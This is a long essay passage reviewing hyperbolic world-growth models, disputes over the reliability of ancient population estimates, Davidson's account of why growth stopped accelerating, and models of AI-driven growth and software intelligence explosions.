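Some readers have tried to turn the explosion date into a forecast for AI. They reason that history points to extremely fast growth by the early 2040s, that only AI could plausibly cause it, and that transformative AI must therefore arrive by then. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* applies this reasoning by measuring one of Roodman's graphs with a ruler. It defines transformative AI as software that could speed up world growth tenfold, enough to double the world economy within about four years. On the median path, output doubles between 2037 and 2040, which puts transformative AI at about 2037. The spread of simulated paths gives an estimated 10 percent chance by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030.

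The post presents these numbers as a curiosity and advises against relying on them, because forecasts that use information about AI itself are better. It recommends a median well after 2037 and a wider range of dates, both earlier and later. Growth has been slower than the model predicts, so the expected date may keep moving later. But growth could also jump above the predicted path, most likely when transformative AI arrives.

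A more basic problem is that the model assumes higher output still leads to more people, although the demographic transition ended that feedback. If AI workers restored it, the hyperbolic equation might describe growth again, but only once AI could do enough of the work. Output data from before then cannot show when that will happen, so using the model's explosion date to infer when AI will arrive is circular.

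The old parameters might not apply afterwards either. The fitted values of s and B reflect how long it takes to raise and educate people, how much they consume, and how much of their effort goes into new ideas. Copying a trained AI system takes far less time than raising a child, so growth could accelerate faster than it did historically. It could also accelerate more slowly if new ideas are now much harder to find or people are reluctant to hand over important work to AI.

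## Garfinkel's check of the ancient data

Kremer and Roodman took most of their population figures from one book, and most of Hanson's output estimates also derive from it. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel checked how good those figures are and whether they show growth already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. He reported "very little empirical support" for a long hyperbolic trend. He thought that most of the ancient figures were extremely unreliable and that nobody knows much about premodern growth rates, and he did not claim to have found steady growth instead.

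### Where the numbers come from

Kremer and Roodman use three figures from Deevey for the population before 10,000 BCE. The figure for 300,000 BCE, 1 million people, is an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre multiplied by an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres. Hanson preferred newer figures, but Roodman doubts that they are more reliable. One of them, half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, but the density and area stated in the paper multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to Weiss about this, Weiss readily assumed the paper contained an error. Another comes from genetic evidence, which indicates how many ancestors contributed to the present gene pool. As one commenter told Garfinkel, that number can fall while total population rises, for instance when a tribe with better farming wipes out its neighbours.

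From 10,000 BCE to 1900, the main source is McEvedy and Jones's atlas. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and he and Jones admit that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, traces the atlas's estimate for before 10,000 BCE partly to the density of living gorillas. Garfinkel traced the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph, and they are suspiciously regular. Between 4000 and 1000 BCE they run 7, 14, 27 and 50 million people, close to one doubling every thousand years, which looks more like an assumption about growth than measurements.

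In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Guinnane (2021) reconstructed how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their later figures. They worked backward from the earliest census, gave the same growth rate to countries they thought were similar, and guessed how many people each kind of economy could feed. In their atlas, Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and 35 percent of countries have identical growth between year 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones admit that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but they give figures for it anyway.

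The most important choice for measuring acceleration was the world population in year 1, which McEvedy and Jones put at 170 million. They defended this figure by saying it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve" that they believed everyone agreed on. One of the main data points for testing how population grew therefore depends partly on a prior belief about how it grew.

Income estimates add little independent information. De Long's rule infers ancient incomes from population growth, adding about $1,165 per person for each percentage point of growth. His early output figures are population multiplied by these incomes, so a spurious acceleration in population would produce a larger one in output. Maddison later published estimates for some of the same years, in which income per person fell from $467 in year 1 to $453 in 1000 and then rose to $566 by 1500. De Long's method has it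 rising from $404 to $494 and then to $512 over the same years.

### Why the published series agree

Roodman writes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but that they are not independent. Authors have copied earlier figures, adjusted them or extended them further back. Newberry compared six data sets and found that few, if any, were properly independent. Kremer, Maddison and HYDE, a database of past population and land use, all draw on McEvedy and Jones, who relied on work from the 1940s. Jean-Noël Biraben, who compiled another widely used series, collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past.

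Some economists have been reassured by a US Census Bureau table in which McEvedy and Jones's totals resemble those of other authors. But Guinnane points out that the agreement is "largely by construction", because McEvedy and Jones wanted their totals to be consistent with earlier ones. Averaging ten independent estimates with random errors of similar size would reduce the error to about a third of that in a single estimate, but averaging ten copies of the same estimate wouldn't reduce it.

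Population estimates by authors who did not copy each other can differ widely. Deevey's estimate for 4000 BCE differs from McEvedy and Jones's by a factor of twelve. The United Nations has published a figure of 300 million people for year 1, about 1.8 times McEvedy and Jones's. Newberry could not find out where the UN's early numbers came from. HYDE's error ranges are plus or minus 75 percent for year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, but its compilers do not state how likely the true figure is to fall within them.

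### How interpolation creates a pattern

Suppose a historian has evidence about population at only two dates, a thousand years apart, and fills in the centuries between by assuming constant percentage growth. The completed series has ten intervals with different starting populations but the same growth rate, so a regression on it will appear to show, with great precision, that growth does not depend on population. If the historian had assumed a rising growth rate instead, the same regression would find acceleration. Roodman left HYDE's evenly spaced estimates out of his series because such filled-in values add "spurious information content".

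McEvedy and Jones's belief in constant growth would pull B toward zero within the periods they filled in. They also inferred population from the type of economy, which could create a false link between population and technology. Guinnane objects that a regression using such figures as a stand-in for economic growth reflects the atlas's assumptions more than it reflects growth.

Ordinary errors also bias the estimate of B. If a population figure is too high, growth after that date will look too slow, so the regression pairs a large population with slow growth, which lowers B. Bad data can therefore hide a real acceleration as well as create a false one, so failure to find acceleration in the ancient figures is weak evidence that there was none.

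### The regression on data to 1700

Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to the population series from 10,000 BCE, adding the observations one at a time. With data up to 1700, his interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. World population rose about 150-fold over that period, so the growth rate would have fallen by nearly two-thirds at the lower end of the interval and risen twelvefold at the upper end. The estimate was significantly below 1 but did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750.

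Giving longer intervals more weight, as Kremer did, made B significantly positive for most end dates. But Garfinkel traced this result mostly to the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when the population supposedly grew from 4 million to 5 million. Without that interval, B was again not significantly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. He also found that an exponential fitted the data better than a hyperbola with B = 1 from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

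When a regression includes the modern period, a positive B may show only that growth became faster at some point. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows by 2 percent a year. A regression on this series gives a B well above zero, even though the growth rate within each period doesn't depend on population size.

Roodman replied that this example ignores the pattern of the errors. A wrong model usually misses in the same direction for many observations in a row, and Kremer had tested for such patterns. Roodman also complained that "roughly proportional" growth, the hypothesis under test, was too vague for any data to refute. Garfinkel accepted this criticism and proposed that, if the hypothesis is true, accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible treatment of random shocks should give an estimate of B that is not significantly below 0.5.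 His own regression assumed normally distributed errors, so Roodman's method might give a different answer. Given the quality of the data, Garfinkel would put little weight on any result that depended on how the errors were modeled.

### The population in year 1

Christiano thought that regressions on short intervals were a poor way to use such noisy figures. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he compared growth over two long periods instead. If population grew fivefold from year 1 to 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, before year 1. Nobody thinks it grew nearly that much, so growth must have been faster after year 1 than before it, regardless of the regression results.

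Fivefold is a round number on the high side. In Kremer's series, the population grew 3.6-fold, from 170 million to 610 million. Projecting that growth rate back implies an earlier increase of about 1,800-fold. The series shows only a 43-fold increase, so the argument still works if the figures are right.

But Christiano went on to explain that it depends heavily on the population figure for year 1. He moved the end of the later period to 1500, because anyone who believes in a separate industrial takeoff would start it by then. If population only doubled between year 1 and 1500, the same projection gives growth of 2^(10,000/1,500), or about 100-fold, which is much more plausible. The table repeats the calculation with Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500, changing only the population in year 1.

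| Population in year 1 | Annual growth before year 1 | Annual growth, year 1 to 1500 | Later growth projected back 10,000 years | Increase from 10,000 BCE to year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer's series) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 450-fold | 43-fold |
| 231 million (1.36 times) | 0.041% | 0.041% | 58-fold | 58-fold |
| 255 million (1.5 times) | 0.042% | 0.034% | 30-fold | 64-fold |
| 340 million (2 times) | 0.044% | 0.015% | 4-fold | 85-fold |

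If the true population in year 1 was 36 percent above the atlas figure, growth did not accelerate between the two periods. If it was 50 percent above, growth slowed. An error in year 1 has a large effect on the later growth rate because that period covers only 1,500 years, but it hardly changes the earlier rate, which is averaged over ten millennia. If the later period ends in 1700 instead, removing the acceleration requires an error of about 73 percent, which is still just inside HYDE's range.

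An error in the other direction would make the acceleration stronger, so the calculation is not evidence for steady growth. Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures for year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but also one against it, since growth in that period was slower than a hyperbola would predict. His view therefore stayed close to what it was before he looked at the period.

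### China's surges

China has better records than most places. Newberry notes that when the demographer John Durand graded another author's historical estimates for reliability, the only pre-1750 estimates to receive better than a C were those for China. Christiano considered the Chinese population series the only data set under discussion that could count as evidence on its own. He thought it was compatible with continuous acceleration after averaging out short-term swings.

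The series is hard to interpret because the swings are so large. In McEvedy and Jones's estimates, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200. This growth of about 0.35 percent a year was faster than world population growth in the sixteenth century in Kremer's data, but it did not last. China's population then more than doubled in the eighteenth century, which looks like a strong acceleration, but Garfinkel attributes much of this growth to expanding trade and to American crops, which farmers could grow on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. He cites estimates in which Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter.

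If those estimates are right, a rising population growth rate is poor evidence that more people were producing more ideas. Kremer's theory could still hold over longer periods. Christiano regarded a few centuries of Chinese stagnation as the kind of random variation that a model covering ten thousand years should allow for.

### Radiocarbon dates as a measure of population

Archaeologists can also estimate changes in population without using the atlas. Living things absorb carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die, so the amount left in a piece of charcoal or bone indicates its age. Because the level of carbon-14 in the air has varied, researchers use a calibration curve to convert each measurement into a range of possible calendar dates, with a probability for each. They then add up these probabilities for all the samples from a region. If more people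 leave behind more hearths and bones, the total should show relative changes in population, though not the number of people.

The method has several known biases. Old material is more likely to have rotted or washed away, so researchers scale up the older totals. Rapid changes in the calibration curve can produce false spikes. Archaeologists also date some periods more often than others. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, found many dates for southern Asia between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago but none before or after, and suspected that research habits were the reason. Christiano raised the problem that people who take up farming also change what they leave behind, so the number of datable remains per person may change just when growth does, which would directly affect any test for acceleration.

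Garfinkel worked from the graphs in published radiocarbon studies and did no statistical analysis of his own. Most of the graphs showed a large, concentrated burst of growth, which the researchers often attributed to intensive agriculture, followed in many regions by a flat or falling population. Growth over the few thousand years containing a burst was often about as fast as the usual estimates for year 1 to 1500, which again suggests that growth in that later period may not have been unusual. Christiano answered that random shocks to a smoothly accelerating process would also produce such bursts. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are almost useless for choosing between the two explanations.

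*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, by Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, is a more formal analysis that used 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. It found that the population there grew very steadily between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, by an average of 0.041 percent a year, with an error of 0.003 percentage points. At that rate, population doubles every 1,700 years. Europeans who were farming or taking it up grew at about the same rate as these foragers. The paper reports that scaling up the older totals makes little difference to its results.

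Over those 7,000 years, the implied population of Wyoming and Colorado rose about 17-fold. With a B of 0.5, the growth rate should have roughly quadrupled, but the trend was close to exponential. This is evidence against acceleration within the region, though not a direct test of Kremer's model, in which growth depends on how many people share ideas, not how many live nearby. The region's average growth rate also agrees with the 0.037 percent in Kremer's series for 10,000 BCE to year 1, which gives Kremer's average some independent support. It gives no such support for the centuries between year 1 and 1500, which the radiocarbon series in this comparison mostly do not cover.

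Such slow growth requires births and deaths to stay nearly in balance. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, at the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04 percent a year, and 4.15 would double that rate. They infer that something common to all these populations, such as the global climate or human biology, held growth down. A Malthusian limit that rose slowly as technology improved would also have kept births and deaths nearly in balance.

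### Booms, busts and shared shocks

Newer studies find much more variation around the average. *A model of long-term population growth* (Freeman, Gil and colleagues, 2024) summarises three decades of archaeology as long stretches of roughly exponential growth, among foragers as well as farmers, broken by declines and by periods when population fluctuated around a constant level. Many researchers now find several waves of growth after the adoption of agriculture, which was once treated as a single event. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* notes that counts of settlements and houses in Europe between 7000 and 3000 BCE also show booms and busts, so these are not just a product of the radiocarbon method.

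Lima and colleagues looked for acceleration inside such waves. In eight regions on six continents, they found that growth repeatedly sped up as population rose, then slowed. The Middle East had eight waves between 12,000 and 8,000 years ago, and Europe had ten over the past 8,000 years. They see the same positive feedback in these waves as in the Industrial Revolution.

This supports the idea that a larger population can grow faster, but their equation does not lead to a singularity. It has the form

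growth rate = R − c × population − w / population,

where R, c and w are constants. The last term represents the benefit of cooperation. It lets growth speed up while the population is small, but the growth rate can never exceed R, and competition, measured by c, eventually lowers it. The waves may also be partly a result of the method. Lima and colleagues smoothed the data with a 200-year moving average, which makes a sudden change look gradual and can turn random variation into waves.

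*Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* finds that between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, populations on all six inhabited continents had growth cycles lasting several centuries. The cycles had matching rhythms and were often in step with changes in solar activity. The study suggests that stable climates allowed populations to grow in many places at once. If so, regional booms and busts would tend not to cancel out in world totals. Even a perfect count for year 1 might then reflect a temporary peak or trough, and growth measured from that date would be misleading.

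### Rejecting B = 1 and rejecting acceleration

Garfinkel's main hypothesis was that growth had been proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. Roodman objected that this was the wrong hypothesis to test, because any B above zero, including his own estimate of 0.55, leads to a singularity. He wrote that an essay rejecting only B = 1 would be better titled "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?", and that readers could easily mistake a rejection of B = 1 for a rejection of accelerating growth in general.

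Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism" and agreed that B > 0 was the more important hypothesis. He said the essay mixed the two hypotheses partly because he had started by testing B = 1 and had not fully rewritten it. Another reason was that the radiocarbon graphs might allow a weak judgement between B = 0 and B = 1, but not between B = 0 and B = 0.3, so he had tested B = 1 on those data and B > 0 on the atlas figures.

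His interval of −0.2 to 0.5 therefore rules out Kremer's simple model, if the data are sound, but doesn't settle whether there will be a singularity. At 3 percent growth, the singularity would be 67 years away if B is 0.5 and 333 years away if B is 0.1, and there would be none if B is zero or less.

Garfinkel and Roodman also used the data for different purposes. Garfinkel was mainly testing Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Every explanation has to account for faster growth after 1800, so only the earlier data can show whether growth had been accelerating all along. Roodman was mainly extrapolating, so he had no reason to throw away the best-measured centuries. But a fit dominated by those centuries is weak evidence that the same equation held for the previous ten thousand years.

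### Claims that survive large errors

Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution by far more than errors in the data could explain. In Kremer's series, population grew by 0.075 percent a year from year 1 to 1700 and by 0.57 percent a year from 1700 to 1950. Even if the true population in 1700 was 50 percent higher than Kremer's figure, an error twice HYDE's margin for that date, growth after 1700 was still four times as fast as before. Output accelerated even more, because income per person rose too.

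An earlier acceleration also holds despite errors in the data, at least as a difference between long averages. Even if only two people had been alive in 1 million BCE, growth to 4 million by 10,000 BCE would have averaged 0.0015 percent a year. The average over the next ten millennia was more than twenty times as high. But nobody can reliably say whether growth between 10,000 BCE and 1500 rose gradually, jumped once or fluctuated without a trend, because plausible errors in a single figure reverse the answer.

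Karnofsky had used the long acceleration to argue in a series of posts that this could be the most important century in history. On his blog Cold Takes, he considered how his arguments would change if better data showed that the acceleration was not real. His best guess was that the acceleration is a reasonable, though ambiguous, reading of the record. If he was wrong, he would no longer rely on Roodman's extrapolation. He would still have his theoretical argument that most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth if machines can do both research and production, but it would be somewhat weaker without a historical precedent for the feedback.

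He was also answering people who demand exceptionally strong evidence for transformative AI because it would break a pattern of constant growth. To answer them, he only needs to show that growth rates have changed greatly before, and the Industrial Revolution is enough to show that. Christiano similarly thought history suggests only that "maybe, maybe not" is the right answer about future acceleration, so forecasters should look at the technology itself.

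Karnofsky would replace Roodman's forecast with Hanson's growth modes, but that replacement is less secure. Hanson estimated the length and pace of the farming mode from output figures based on the same ancient population data, so errors in that data would affect his forecast too.

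## Davidson's explanation of why growth stopped accelerating, and what AI would change

Growth sped up a great deal between 1700 and 1900, whatever it did before 1500. It then stopped accelerating in the leading economies. US income per person has risen by about 1.8 percent a year since 1870, with no lasting change in pace. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) explains both the acceleration and its end by changes in labour. Labour used to be an accumulable input, because higher output fed more people, who had more ideas. When birth rates fell in the late nineteenth century, that link broke and growth became steady. AI able to replace workers would restore the link, since an economy could use its higher output to build more AI systems.

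### When the acceleration stopped

In Roodman's series, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a simple extrapolation puts 30 percent growth only decades away. However, Davidson compared figures for three leading economies, the United States, England and France, by eye and saw clear acceleration in data starting in 1700 or 1800 but very little in data starting in 1900.

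Catch-up growth in poorer countries hid this change in the world totals until about 1970. From then until 2020, world output rose 5.4-fold, but growth did not speed up. Acceleration had paused before and later resumed. Output rose only 1.7-fold between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, and not at all between 1200 and 1400. If those figures are roughly right, the present pause has lasted fewer years than the earlier ones, but output has grown much more during it. Davidson takes that as weak evidence that the pause has a lasting cause.

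### How falling birth rates could end it

Davidson identifies the demographic transition as the lasting reason growth stopped accelerating. After about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children and used extra output to live better and educate those children. Capital and technology still accumulated, but labour no longer grew in response to output.

Two well-known models of very long-run growth include a switch of this kind. In Charles Jones's 2001 model, people have fewer children once they are rich enough. In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, fertility falls once technology advances fast enough. Both models produce accelerating growth followed by steady growth, but this gives them only limited support because economists designed them to reproduce a transition they already knew about.

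The timing fits, since growth at the frontier stopped accelerating within a few decades of the fall in births. But research effort did not slow along with population, because the leading countries put a rising share of their resources into research during the twentieth century and more countries joined them. Davidson says this makes the lack of acceleration more surprising. Falling births alone can't explain why so much extra research failed to speed up growth, so ideas must also have been getting harder to find.

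Two things changed, and the dispute is over which ended the acceleration. Davidson argues it was the birth rate. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had still responded to output, even with returns to research falling as steeply as they have. Without that response, acceleration would have ended even if returns had fallen much more gently. A small version of Roodman's multi-input model is enough to check both claims.

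### The three-quarters threshold

Suppose that only capital K and technology A respond to output, and write

Y = A × K^α × (everything else).

The exponent α measures how much capital matters. If α is 0.3, doubling capital alone raises output by about 23 percent. A fixed share of output goes into capital, and another fixed share goes into research, where it adds to technology at the rate

dA/dt = s × A^φ × Y.

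This φ is on Roodman's scale, where it describes how the yield from a unit of output spent on research depends on the level of technology. At φ = 0, each unit always adds the same amount to technology. At φ = −3.0, the value he calculated from US data for 1930 to 2015, doubling the level of technology cuts the yield to an eighth. Jones's φ is higher by 1 because his equation measures research input in researchers rather than output, and better technology raises each worker's output. On Jones's scale, Roodman's figure becomes −2.0, close to the −2.1 that Bloom and colleagues found.

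Dividing the research equation by A^φ and adding up over time shows that A^(1−φ) grows in proportion to all the research spending there has ever been. Capital, ignoring depreciation, grows in proportion to all past investment. Since both totals are fixed shares of the same output, they eventually rise together, and so

A is proportional to K^(1/(1−φ)).

With φ = −3, the exponent is 1/4, so sixteen times as much capital goes with twice as much technology. Putting this back into the production function makes output proportional to K^(α + 1/4). Capital's growth rate is proportional to output divided by capital, which is K^(α − 3/4). If α is above 0.75, more capital means faster growth, and the equation leads to a singularity. If α is below 0.75, growth slows as capital piles up, unless something else keeps growing. For any negative φ the threshold is

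α > −φ/(1−φ),

which is what Roodman's general condition for instability reduces to in this case.

In his illustrative economy, capital, population and skills each have an exponent of 0.3, and natural resources have the remaining 0.1. Capital's exponent, α, is well under the threshold, so growth depends on the labour force. If population grows by 1 percent a year and skills per person stay the same, output growth settles at 1.33 percent. If AI lets capital do everything that people and their skills used to do, capital takes over their exponents, α becomes 0.9, and growth explodes.

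The same US data, with the same steeply falling returns to research, are compatible with both steady growth and a singularity. Which one follows depends on how much of labour's work machines can take over. To raise α from 0.3 to 0.75, machines would have to take over three-quarters of that work, weighted by pay.

This result depends on several assumptions. The shares of output going to research and investment stay fixed. Research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so automation affects both equally. The Cobb-Douglas form sets the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, which keeps α constant however many machines there are, so the jump from 0.3 to 0.9 has to be assumed. If the elasticity were above 1, capital's share of output would rise by itself as machines multiplied, which is how many of the models that Davidson reviews produce explosive growth. The tasks left to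 people would instead hold output back if the elasticity were below 1, even if machines did most tasks.

The threshold also doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. With α = 0.9 and φ = −3, the feedback exponent B for output is 0.15/1.15, or 0.13. Starting from 3 percent growth, the economy would take about 230 years to reach 30 percent growth and about 256 years to reach the singularity. Explosive growth this century would therefore need a jump at the start as well as acceleration afterwards. Such a jump is possible because growth in a fully automated economy equals the investment share times output per dollar of capital, minus depreciation. If people invest a quarter of output and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year, the economy grows by about 3 percent when each dollar of capital yields 33 cents of output a year, and by 30 percent when it yields $1.40. Initial growth therefore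 depends on how cheap and productive AI systems and robots are.

### Two estimates of φ that cannot both hold throughout

The same algebra gives the range of φ in which Davidson's account works. Growth accelerates if φ is above −9 when α is 0.9, but only if φ is above −0.43 when α is 0.3. Between those two values of φ, growth accelerates while labour is accumulable and stops accelerating when it isn't. The modern US estimate of φ is −3.0, well inside that range, so both of his claims hold in this model.

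On the same scale, Roodman's fits to long-run world output imply values of φ outside that range: 0.07 for the full series and 0.20 for his preferred one. The table shows what φ = 0 and φ = −3 imply for an economy growing at 3 percent, with labour constant and depreciation left out.

| | Capital as now (α = 0.3) | Capital that also does labour's work (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 (close to the long-run fit) | B = 0.23, singularity in 144 years | B = 0.47, singularity in 70 years |
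| φ = −3 (modern US data) | no singularity | B = 0.13, singularity in 256 years |

If φ had stayed near zero, falling birth rates would not have ended the acceleration, because capital and technology would have sustained it. But φ can't have been −3 all along. World output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019. With a B of 0.13, the growth rate would have risen only about fourfold over that time, but in Roodman's series it rose a hundredfold between 5000 BCE and 1900 alone.

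One possible explanation is that φ fell, perhaps because the easier discoveries of the industrial era ran out. Diminishing returns would then be part of the reason the acceleration ended. Davidson accepts this possibility, but adds that returns might improve again if technological opportunities come in clusters. Another possibility is that the long-run fit overestimates φ. It treats the Industrial Revolution as part of one continuous feedback process, so any one-time change around 1800 that made research more productive would raise the estimate. The modern estimate could also be too low. If the accounts missed much of the research inventors did in 1930, research effort has grown less than recorded, and its yield has fallen less.

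Forecasts of growth after full automation depend only partly on which value of φ is correct. Both values give a singularity when α is 0.9, but the dates differ by almost two centuries.

### Steady growth from rising research effort

Jones's theory of semi-endogenous growth explains the steady growth of the past 150 years differently. Ideas keep getting harder to find, but research effort keeps growing, and the two offset each other. In his equation, with λ = 1, the growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of research effort divided by 1 − φ. If φ is −2.1 on his scale and research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3 percent a year.

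Steady growth then lasts only as long as research effort keeps rising. If effort levelled off in this example, technology growth would halve within 25 years and fall to a third of its initial rate within 50. The supply of researchers ultimately depends on the size of the population. The United Nations expects population growth to slow throughout this century, so the theory predicts that income growth will slow as well.

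Davidson gives about 75 percent weight to the view that population growth ultimately explains the modern record, so his disagreement with a strict semi-endogenous account is mainly about why the earlier acceleration ended. He is drawn to Jones's theory because it avoids a coincidence. Most models that explain technology instead of assuming it produce constant growth only if some parameter has one exact value. In the worked example, that value is α = 0.75. Growth reaches a singularity above it and fades below it, and there is no reason for a real economy to have exactly that value. Jones's theory needs only a population that grows at a constant percentage rate, which at least has a basis in biology.

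The US record fits that requirement poorly. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. A defender of the theory can reply that a growing share of workers went into research and that other countries contributed ideas too. That may well be right, but it means growth stayed steady only because these trends happened to offset the slowdown in population growth, and the share of workers in research can't rise forever.

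Pietro Peretto's 2020 model avoids the coincidence by having market forces hold growth steady. In the model, research has increasing returns, but its success attracts new firms, which spread research spending more thinly. Davidson doubts the model because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that output would go to infinity if a government banned new firms. He concludes that economists have no convincing theory in which steady growth lasts, and that stagnation and explosive growth are both plausible.

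### The 2021 probabilities

In the main text of his report, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 10 percent. He multiplies a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it then produces explosive growth. His best guess, given in an appendix, is about 30 percent, though he adds that on another day he might have said 15 or 60. He gives a roughly 40 percent chance that world output per person grows by less than 1.5 percent a year, 25 percent that it grows at something like the recent pace, and 8 percent that growth increases greatly but stops short of explosive.

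Davidson also breaks down the 30 percent in the appendix. He gave a 45 percent chance that a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top professional could do remotely, would exist by 2080. Given such an AI, he put the chance that the economy would tend toward explosive growth at 80 percent, and the chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it at 75 percent. Multiplying the three gives 27 percent, and a small allowance for explosive growth without AI brings the total close to 30.

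Long-run history affects only the 80 percent figure, which rests largely on theories in which ideas drive growth. Cutting that figure to 60 percent because the historical evidence seems unconvincing would lower the overall estimate to about 20 percent. Raising the chance of a virtual worker from 45 to 90 percent, with everything else unchanged, would raise the estimate to about 54 percent. This was the input that events after 2021 were most likely to change. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) forecasts AI progress instead of world output, so it does not update the 2021 estimate.

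Experts on economic growth were far more sceptical. In a 2018 survey by Peter Christensen and colleagues, the average forecast for growth in world output per person until 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, and no expert gave growth above 6 percent a year even a 10 percent chance. The researchers showed them data only for 1900 to 2000 and did not ask about advanced AI. The experts rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10. Davidson still regards their scepticism as the strongest evidence from mainstream forecasting against explosive growth, though nobody knows how many had considered the mechanism and rejected it.

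Davidson also made a forecast from historical data alone, to test how much it matters that Roodman's fitted curve implies a current growth rate well above the actual one. Davidson's model divides the past into periods in which output rose by 60 percent, and records how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. It then starts from the current growth rate and applies changes drawn at random from that list, with recent ones somewhat more likely to be drawn. The median date for 30 percent growth is 2093, compared with the early 2040s in Roodman's model. Davidson's model gives a 10 percent chance that 30 percent growth comes by 2036, and a 15 percent chance that it never comes.

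The disputed ancient figures matter less to such forecasts than one might expect. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model to shorter series, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% for data starting in 1300, but not for data starting in 1600. The model needs only a few centuries of slow growth before the rise to put the chance above 50%. But Davidson would not trust either model unless AI made it possible to accumulate labour again.

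### When AI does AI research

In the 2021 scenario, the economy has to build machines before they can replace workers, which takes time even if growth is fast. A narrower feedback loop could run through software alone. More efficient AI software lets the same computers run more copies of an AI researcher, and the copies improve the software further. Research labour then grows without new factories, new chips or higher world output.

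The usual model has the same form as Jones's research equation. Let A now stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose it grows at a rate proportional to

A^(−β) × E^λ,

where E is the amount of research labour and β measures how fast improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This is the hyperbolic equation with B = λ − β, so software explodes if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

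Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, illustrate the model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.39 and a B of 0.39. If software initially improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the singularity comes after about 17 months. They do not present this as a forecast.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling research effort more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas duplicated research would push λ below 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity. But a lower λ would probably come with a lower β, because the data mainly determine their ratio. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 gives a B of 0.28, which delays the singularity by about seven months.

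Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random. The threshold stays at r = 1, but their model gives a range of dates for the explosion instead of a single date, and the range does not narrow in relative terms as the explosion approaches. They also calculate how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady progress. Suppose each improvement makes the software 10 percent better, and the observer already knows the starting pace and how strong any acceleration would be. By their formula, the observer needs about 29 improvements to be right 95 percent of the time. In the illustration, these take roughly 11 of the 17 months and make the software 16 times better. Real observers know much less, so they would probably need longer.

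As in Ord's analysis, there is no singularity if new software takes any fixed time to come into use. With r above 1, each delay period eventually multiplies the logarithm of software quality by about r, so quality grows doubly exponentially. This growth could still be extremely fast if the delay is a few weeks.

The word "explosion" refers to several different claims in this literature. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. An ordinary feedback loop is a much weaker condition than either, and most technologies have one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes, for example, that better chips run better tools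 for designing chips.

There is good evidence of a feedback loop in AI research, but much less evidence about r. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI measured 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each human workday in its research organisation. Li and colleagues caution that this figure counts the agents' running time, not effective research labour, and that computing power was growing at the same time.

The most contested assumption is that more copies of an AI researcher produce more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. It therefore separates efficiency, meaning research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Efficiency gains act like population growth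 among automated researchers. Capability gains open up tasks that no number of weaker researchers could do, but they can't drive growth forever because the share can't exceed 100 percent.

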